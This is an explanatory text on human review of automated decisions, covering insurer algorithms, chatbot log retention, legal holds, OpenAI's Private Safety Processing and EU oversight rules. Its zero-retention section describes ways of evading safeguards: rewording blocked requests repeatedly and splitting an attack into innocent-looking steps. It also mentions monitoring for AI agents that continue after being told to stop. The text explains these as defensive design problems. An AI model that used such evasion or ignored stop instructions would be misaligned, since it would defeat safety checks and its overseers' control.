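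In *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the nH Predict tool uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much they will recover, how much therapy they will get and what help they will need at home. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors decides. It also says these doctors don't rely on nH Predict and that it doesn't use the tool to refuse care.

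It also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The tool could therefore affect refusals without deciding any of them. If it predicts a stay of 14 days instead of 21, a coordinator might schedule the review a week earlier, and a medical director might then end coverage a week earlier. The patient's protection depends on how carefully the director reads the file.

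The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that staff had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction. Citing an investigation by the news site STAT, it says that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target would leave no room for clinical judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to the average of a coordinator's cases, one patient could stay longer only if others left sooner. UnitedHealth denies these allegations and says that coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgement.

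In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The remaining two depend on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement and how much money it expected to save. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the 1% target existed.

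The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of new staff or stricter policies, or show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

The case is still far from trial. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), as of August 2026 lawyers had not questioned any witnesses about the facts under oath, and neither side had argued whether the plaintiffs could represent a class.

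### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of refusals "are reversed" on appeal, and call this a 90% error rate. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and adds that the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

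The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Their source covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance, so the rate in Medicare Advantage could be quite different. PBS, using federal data, gives the same rate for more than 49 million refusals in 2021. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

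Even if 90% of appeals succeed, the error rate among all refusals could be much lower, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. In the following invented example, two insurers each refuse 10,000 claims and receive 200 appeals, and every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Right refusals | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 180 | 180 |
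| Appeals against right refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals that were wrong | 10% | 90% |

At insurer A, 18% of wrongly refused patients appeal, compared with about 0.2% of correctly refused patients. At insurer B, 2% of each group appeal. The two insurers have identical appeal statistics, but B wrongly refuses nine times as many patients.

If a is the share of refusals that patients appeal and v is the share of appeals that succeed, the true error rate can be anywhere from a × v to 1 − a × (1 − v), assuming the appeal decisions are correct. With the plaintiffs' figures of 0.2% for the appeal rate and 90% for the success rate, the range runs from 0.18% to 99.98%, so these figures barely narrow down the error rate.

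Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a U.S. House committee, was more cautious in a letter quoted in a second ProPublica article. She cited figures in which about 80% of refusals were overturned on appeal, and wrote that similar rates at Cigna would suggest that PxDx was making patients pay for care their insurance should cover. Such rates would show that this happens to some patients, but not how often.

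A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, because the patient may have sent new evidence. Some people with strong cases never appeal, perhaps because they are too ill or don't understand why they were refused. An insurer can avoid both problems by having independent doctors read the full records for a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If 10% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true rate. At $300 per review, this would cost $120,000, a twentieth of what Cigna expected to save each year on the nerve test alone.

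### What the law asks of the reviewer

California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Judge Drozd found that Cigna would have violated this law if the patients' allegations were true. A newer California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. It also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where relevant, the patient's medical history. It bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so arguing that PxDx isn't an algorithm would not exempt Cigna.

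An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. That seems to rule out signing a batch of refusals unread. A similar test in European law is whether a person's involvement in an automated decision is meaningful.

State laws offer less protection to Medicare Advantage patients because federal law overrides many of them, as it did in the UnitedHealth case. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires these plans to have a physician or another professional with suitable expertise review any refusal based on medical necessity. In 2024 CMS told insurers that software may help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage. Under that guidance,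 UnitedHealth may use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge, but it can't stop payment unless a doctor finds a reason in the patient's own condition.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test their reviewers. To enforce the rules, a regulator needs records of what the doctor read.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, CMS began piloting software-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. The program had previously required advance approval for few services. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

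A clinic can ask for approval before treatment, or it can treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company uses artificial intelligence and other tools to check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The clinic can resubmit a refused request with more evidence.

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. The companies therefore have a financial reason to refuse requests, and they also supply the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrong refusals. Suppose a company earns 10% of the saving on a $10,000 procedure. It earns $1,000 if its clinician confirms the refusal and the clinic gives up, but nothing if the clinician approves the procedure. Twenty minutes of a doctor's time would cost much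 less than $1,000, so careful review is affordable here, unlike for Cigna's $135 claims. But the company loses money whenever careful review leads to an approval, unless the quality adjustment makes up for it.

A wrong refusal can also do more harm under WISeR than under PxDx, where the patient has already had the treatment. When a clinic asks for approval in advance under WISeR, a patient who is wrongly refused may wait in pain or give up on the operation. CMS should therefore track how long patients wait and what happens to refused requests that clinics don't resubmit. Like the success rate of appeals, the success rate of resubmitted requests is a flawed measure, because clinics are likely to resubmit their strongest cases.

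### Telling real review from a signature

Very short review times are good evidence that no real review took place. Nobody can read a procedure code, a diagnosis and a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds, let alone a medical history. Long times don't show that the doctor reviewed the claim, because it can stay open on the screen while the doctor does something else. Averages can also mislead, because a director who spends an hour on ten difficult claims and then signs another 2,990 unread has the same 1.2-second average as one who spends the hour glancing at all 3,000. An insurer should therefore log the time spent on each claim and the size of each batch. How insurers use such data can also affect review speed. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, which could encourage them to work faster.

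A log of the files a doctor opened is a more direct way to check whether they considered the patient's circumstances, as SB 1120 requires. If they never opened the medical record and its contents appeared nowhere else on the screen, they can't have considered it. Some refusals don't need the record, for example when the plan excludes a treatment for everyone. Doctors can also open a file without reading it, so the insurer should ask them to name the fact in the record that supports the refusal. An auditor can then check a sample of these reasons.

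The share of proposed refusals that doctors overturn is harder to interpret. If doctors overturn 0.1% of them, the software may be wrong only once in 1,000 cases and the doctors catch every error, or it may be wrong in 5% of cases and they catch at most one error in 50. Comparing doctors can help distinguish these situations. If the insurer assigns claims at random and one doctor overturns 6% while another overturns none out of 2,000, the mix of cases can't explain the difference. At least one of them is judging badly, and a second review of their cases can show which.

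Planted test cases are the strongest measure, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. For PxDx, a test case could have codes that don't match the list but a medical record that clearly justifies the procedure. If a doctor signs all 60 such refusals, an auditor can be about 95% confident that the doctor catches fewer than 5% of errors of this kind. The test should also include correct refusals, since a doctor who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The log of opened files helps explain a poor result. A doctor who had the record but ignored it may have been influenced by automation bias or pressure to hurry, while a doctor whose screen never showed the record could not have caught the error.

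An insurer saves money when its doctors miss wrong refusals, so it has little reason to make these tests difficult. A regulator or outside auditor should design them and keep the answers secret until the doctors have decided. CMS could do this in WISeR by sending every company the same invented requests and linking part of each company's payment to its results.

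## Keeping or deleting chatbot conversations

Once an insurer deletes its log, an auditor can no longer check what an insurance doctor opened. Chatbot companies also have to decide how long to keep conversations, which are often more private because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a few use them to plan crimes. As with the online shop's decision log, deleting conversations early leaves less to steal but can destroy evidence a user needs.

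### How long companies keep chats

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists retention periods for personal plans of its chatbot, Claude. One column below gives the periods that applied in July 2026. The other gives the periods OpenAI listed in November 2026 for its API, which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A classifier here is software that scores a conversation for signs of rule-breaking.

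| Record | Claude, personal plans | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | 30 days or until the customer deletes them, depending on the feature |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days | 30 more days for some features |
| Flagged chats | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | Up to 30 days, with the same exceptions |
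| Chats that an employee has read | No separate period | No separate period |

Anthropic may also keep chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user lets it train models on them. It keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down and the data submitted with it, for five years.

In 2025 OpenAI kept an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, and then erased it within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. In late 2025 Google's privacy notice for its chatbot Gemini set a default retention period of 18 months, which users could change. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google disconnected the reviewed copy from the user's account and then kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original.

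Because the reviewed chat is disconnected from the user's account, Google can't use it to recognise a repeat offender or reconsider a decision about a particular user, though it can still help train a classifier.

### Why flagged chats last longer

A company that deletes everything after 30 days has trouble recognising repeated misuse. If a user asks in January and again in October how to make a poison, each request looks like a first attempt. Reviewers also need the text to decide appeals, because they can't tell from a score whether a remark was a threat or a line from a novel. Police may ask for a conversation months after a crime, as investigations often start late, and lawyers may want one too. For example, people sought the chat logs of the suspect in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada after the attack.

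Developers can also use flagged chats to improve the classifier. They can run a new version on old cases to see whether it repeats the old mistakes. They need the false alarms as well as the real violations, because a classifier trained only on violations doesn't learn which chats not to flag.

These purposes don't all justify the same period. A company needs the text for an appeal until the appeal deadline has passed, but it can often train a classifier on a copy with the name removed. Under Anthropic's terms, the two-year limit applies once an automated system flags a chat as a violation, and the terms don't provide for earlier deletion if an employee finds the flag was wrong. If the flags were only as precise as the online shop's, 86 of every 100 chats kept for the longer period would be harmless. A company could keep fewer harmless chats that long by returning each chat to the ordinary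 schedule as soon as a reviewer clears it.

A leaked score is less dangerous than a leaked conversation because it reveals less about the user. But if Anthropic keeps both for the maximum periods, the score outlasts the conversation by five years, and during that time nobody can check whether the score was right. The company should treat an old score as weak evidence, especially if an outdated classifier produced it.

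The retention period also determines how much a single leak can expose. If a company flags 1,000 chats a day and keeps each one for 30 days, it holds 30,000 at any time. If it keeps them for two years, it holds 730,000, so a thief who copies them all gets about 24 times as many. Longer retention leaves more chats that a court can demand, and the company may later find a new use for them, such as training a model.

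### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can override any of these schedules. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in New York. The newspaper alleged that the companies had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it gave users their articles.

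On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, until the court ordered otherwise. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to erase and those that a privacy law might require it to erase. It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, or to API customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their content.

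The publishers argued that deletion was destroying evidence, and might be destroying the most useful evidence first, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation. Suppose ChatGPT reproduces an article in 100 of a million conversations, and users delete 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. The remaining logs would then contain about 44 cases per million instead of 100.

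OpenAI replied that this was speculation. It said the order covered far more data than the publishers needed and forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It also had to build a separate store for the data, which it said only a small legal and security team could access. A ChatGPT user asked to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Judge Wang refused. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection to the order.

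Both sides had reasonable arguments. The publishers couldn't show that users deleted the relevant chats more often, because OpenAI was deleting the chats they needed as evidence. But OpenAI could have kept a random sample of deleted conversations and erased the rest. This would have shown whether deletion distorted the figures, with much less harm to privacy than keeping every chat. A sample would have been less useful for finding copies of a particular article, which also matters in a copyright case.

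OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang approved the change in an order on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its usual deletion schedule. The conversations it had set aside from April to September 2025 stayed in the separate store, and OpenAI still had to preserve data from accounts the publishers had identified.

### How a legal hold works

The order was an unusually large legal hold. In American federal courts, an organisation must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which is often before anyone files one. It has to find the relevant records and suspend their deletion. In a well-designed system, the deletion program checks each record for a hold before erasing it, and staff store the held copies where nobody can use them for other purposes. When the hold ends, the ordinary schedule applies again, and the organisation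 should delete any records already past their deletion date.

If an organisation fails to keep electronic records relevant to a lawsuit, and the loss harms the other side and nothing can replace the records, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the organisation destroyed the records on purpose to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the organisation, or decide the case against it.

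Most holds are narrow. If the customer in the coat case sues, the shop has to keep the coat's file, the return policy and perhaps some similar refusals. The ChatGPT order was broad because nobody knew which conversations contained newspaper articles. OpenAI normally had up to 30 days' worth of deleted chats awaiting erasure, so by the end of the 136-day order it would have had about 166 days' worth. The 30-day delay probably explains why the stored chats start in April even though the judge issued her order in May.

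A promise to delete within 30 days is therefore conditional, and companies usually state the condition. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats longer if the law requires it or to resolve a dispute. A user who presses "delete" can't know whether a hold applies unless the company announces it, as OpenAI did.

### Twenty million conversations for the publishers

A hold requires a company to keep records but not to hand them over, and the two sides had a second dispute about which conversations OpenAI had to share. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and give the publishers only the conversations that seemed to involve their work. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them after removing identifying details.

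OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant, and the publishers' lawyers would receive all the others too. The publishers answered that they couldn't rely on their opponent to choose the evidence. They said they also needed the unrelated conversations, because they had to know the total to show how common copying is, and because OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

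Judge Wang refused to reconsider the order in December, and Judge Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He found that the masking, the court's confidentiality rules and the small size of the sample relative to all of OpenAI's logs gave users enough protection. He also held that the court didn't have to choose the option least burdensome for users. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the lawsuit has compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million chats.

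Masking at this scale will leave some people identifiable. If one conversation in 1,000 still has enough detail to identify its writer, that is 20,000 conversations. The confidentiality rules reduce the harm by barring the publishers' lawyers and experts from publishing the chats, but the lawyers and experts can still read them.

The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so users had not deleted them, or at least OpenAI still had them. The deleted chats that caused the first dispute were a different set. Erasing a conversation in 2023 protected a user better than leaving it in the history.

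### Zero data retention

Neither order affected customers with zero data retention, because a hold applies only to stored data and theirs wasn't stored. Under this arrangement, which OpenAI offers to approved API customers, the company leaves their prompts and the model's answers out of its safety logs and, with minor exceptions, doesn't keep them after processing the request. Some API features still store data, and encrypted temporary data that speeds up repeated requests can stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours.

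Without stored history, OpenAI's older safety systems could judge each request only on its own. An attacker could therefore reword a blocked request hundreds of times. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes another method, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into steps that each look like ordinary research.

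A simple calculation shows how much the history can help. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack. Each of four kinds of request comes from 25% of attackers and 5% of honest customers, and the four are independent of one another. A customer who makes one of these requests has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attacker. A customer who makes all four has about a 1 in 17 chance, which is over 100 times higher. But 16 of every 17 such customers are still honest, so somebody should look at the conversations before closing an account.

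Anthropic's first solution was to keep the content. By August 2026 it required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many organisations can't easily agree to that. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have promised its patients or clients that no outside company would store their information.

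### What Private Safety Processing reports

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. It examines related requests together, so it can detect someone who repeatedly tests the safeguards or spreads an attack over several accounts. It is also meant to catch an AI agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. The content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content in OpenAI's storage but encrypts it with the customer's keys, which OpenAI employees do not have.

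When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, but its employees can't read the flagged conversation.

For this to work, some software has to read text that OpenAI's employees can't. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team responsible for this work at OpenAI, describes the general methods in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which runs a program in a part of the hardware sealed off from the machine's owner, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what is running there. In a system built this way, the chip would first send a signed statement identifying the program. The customer's computer would release the decryption key only if the program matched an approved version.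 The program would then read the conversations inside the sealed area and send out only the alert.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation refers customers to an appendix of that paper for one variant of the system. The central question for customers is what the sealed program can send out. With a hypothetical 16 categories and four levels of severity, each alert would carry at most six bits (2⁶ = 64), far too little to reproduce a document. But an alert in a very narrow category, such as "discusses an unannounced merger", could still reveal a valuable secret to OpenAI. Customers therefore need to know what the categories are and who can change them. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties, and an update could change both the categories and the program.

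*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of sealed hardware still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself, so the guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

### Who can investigate an alert

If OpenAI restricts an account because of an alert, the customer can look up the conversations in its own systems, then appeal and decide which of them to show OpenAI. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia thinks OpenAI's approach moves the burden of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

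The arrangement works well if a bank's employee misuses the bank's account, because the bank has the full record, knows the employee's job and has good reason to stop the misuse. But if the customer is the attacker, the suspect holds the evidence and investigates the case. OpenAI can still close the account, but it has only a category and a severity to go on. Its employees know that a case is under suspicion but have no facts to check it against, so they have even less information than the Dutch civil servants, who at least had the family's file.

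Honest customers can also find it hard to appeal. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may trigger the same alert as a criminal. To clear itself, the firm may have to show OpenAI the confidential work that it chose zero retention to protect. It could disclose only the relevant passages, but then OpenAI couldn't be sure what the firm had left out. The sealed program could help by giving OpenAI a cryptographic fingerprint of the conversations behind each alert. OpenAI couldn't read the text from a properly designed fingerprint, but it could later verify that the customer had submitted the complete, unaltered conversations.

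People who use a product built by one of OpenAI's customers have even less protection, because the appeals in OpenAI's announcement are for customers. If a hospital's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model and an alert leads the hospital to block a patient, the patient has to persuade the hospital to lift the block.

The customer also takes on the risks of storage. To use zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, it must set up storage for the content. Thieves can try to steal that content, and a court can order the customer to preserve it or hand it over. "Zero" refers only to what OpenAI keeps. A law firm that previously kept no copy of its prompts would have to start keeping one.

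### When OpenAI can keep the content after all

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models, even from approved customers, after notifying them in writing, and replace it with one of two other arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores content in encrypted safety logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reads it unless the law requires that. For at least some API features, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If the sample is random, OpenAI could use it, like control referrals, to estimate what its flags miss, although only software would judge the cases.

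Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and let employees read it if the company considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This closes a gap that malicious customers could exploit. OpenAI gives customers advance notice, which is fair to honest ones but also lets malicious ones stop using the affected models before OpenAI has recorded anything.

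OpenAI also keeps an uploaded image for a person to review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in it, whatever the customer's settings. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material and to preserve the reported material for a year.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes. The data stays in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. The monitoring software sends alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reads anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. By late November, business customers could use a test version, and OpenAI had been rolling out Private Safety Processing since September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ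 с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

On 25 November OpenAI also began testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' data from the company while the model processes it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the employee in charge called it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone". So far, only a small group of businesses can use it. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, zero data retention doesn't cover the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT either. A similar preservation order could therefore again stop OpenAI from erasing chats that those users delete.

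## European rules on oversight and on keeping logs

Chatbot companies mostly set their own retention periods unless a court intervenes, but two European Union laws limit this freedom. The AI Act, a 2024 law, will require organisations to keep the logs of "high-risk" systems for at least six months, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Under the AI Act, people must also be able to oversee a high-risk system, and the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone.

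### What the AI Act requires

The Act treats some systems as high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. Refund software belongs to neither group, so the online shop could keep its 90-day retention period. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

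Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the log must at least show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems must record.

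A credit-scoring system might therefore comply with a log that doesn't name the reviewer. The duty to keep logs also covers only logs the system generates automatically. If a reviewer types the reasons for a decision into a separate program, the minimum retention period may not apply to those notes, although they are often the best evidence of what the reviewer considered.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Before a deployer acts on a remote biometric match, two competent people must each verify it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum. *Article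 26*, in the same edition, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither article requires a person to read every decision. Under the AI Act alone, a lender could let software refuse loans while a trained employee watches the overall figures and can switch the software off.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, and Article 19 requires providers, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to governance rules under financial law keep the logs as part of the records that law requires. Article 18 also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An auditor in year five may therefore have documentation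 of how the system was supposed to work but no logs of what it did in particular cases.

### Later dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products, it postponed the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the text of Articles 12, 14, 18, 19 or 26.

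It did confirm a generous exemption for older systems. If a provider sold the first copy of a system before the new start date, later copies are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. For example, a company could buy a copy of a 2027 credit-scoring system in 2029 and use it without the new logging duties. If the provider regularly retrains a model, whether it stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

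The Omnibus also made two changes that could affect reviewers. The European Commission can now limit some duties for AI in products, including those on logs and oversight, where product safety law gives equivalent protection. Organisations no longer have to ensure that all staff who work with AI know enough about it, only take measures to support that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems must still appoint competent, trained overseers.

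### The duty to delete

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers personal data in both ordinary and high-risk systems. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The organisation must also be able to show that it complies.

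The GDPR sets no general limit in days for keeping records, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a limit in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA copied entries from a public register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The register deleted each entry after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reports that the Court found this contrary to the GDPR. A private agency can't keep such an entry longer than the public register does, because the deletion is meant to let the person take part in economic life again.

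The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is usually compatible with the GDPR's duty to delete. During those six months, complying with the AI Act is a lawful reason to keep a log. After that, the organisation needs another reason, such as a legal hold or a period in which customers can still complain. When the last reason ends, it must delete the log or remove everything that identifies a person.

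Data minimisation also limits what goes into the log. To explain a loan refusal, a lender may need to record an income of €2,100 a month and one missed payment, but not a full copy of the applicant's bank statements.

The Omnibus includes a similar rule for bias checks. Under strict conditions, an organisation may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people in the dataset but makes it harder for an outsider to confirm later that the correction worked.

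The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them as still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment took effect.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

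The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the main SCHUFA ruling, limits a lender's ability to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each refusal. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

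The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. The German court found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On that basis, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody might have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

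MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal in OQ's case and whether one of the exceptions applied. The court had already expressed serious doubts about the exception for decisions authorised by law, because the German provision regulates only the use of scores, not how agencies produce them.

After this ruling, the question for a reviewer is how much the score influences the result. Suppose two lenders each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. At the first, an employee looks only at the score, while at the second, an employee checks payslips and existing debts and usually finds that the score was right. The second lender has a good argument that its employee makes the decision, but because the refusal rates are identical, it needs records of what the employee read. It could also have employees decide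 a sample of applications without seeing the score. If they refuse nearly the same people, the score probably doesn't determine the result.

The ruling matters less for a flag that only sends a case to a human reviewer, if nothing happens to the applicant in the meantime. The Dutch childcare-benefit model would probably not meet this condition, because the authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the case.

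### The right to an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets.

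In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had given CK no new information. She sued again, and the second court asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be short and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could write: "Your score was 540 and you needed 600. Without the missed payment last May, it would have been 615." The applicant could then check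 whether the missed payment was theirs. This explanation wouldn't show whether the lender gives missed payments too much weight or whether the model treats some groups unfairly.

If an agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a law that excludes access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did.

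An expert appointed by the Austrian court had also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after it, so that the explanation could be checked. The oldest entries would be a year old by the time the list was complete, so a company that deletes its logs after six months couldn't produce it. The CJEU did not make the list a general requirement.

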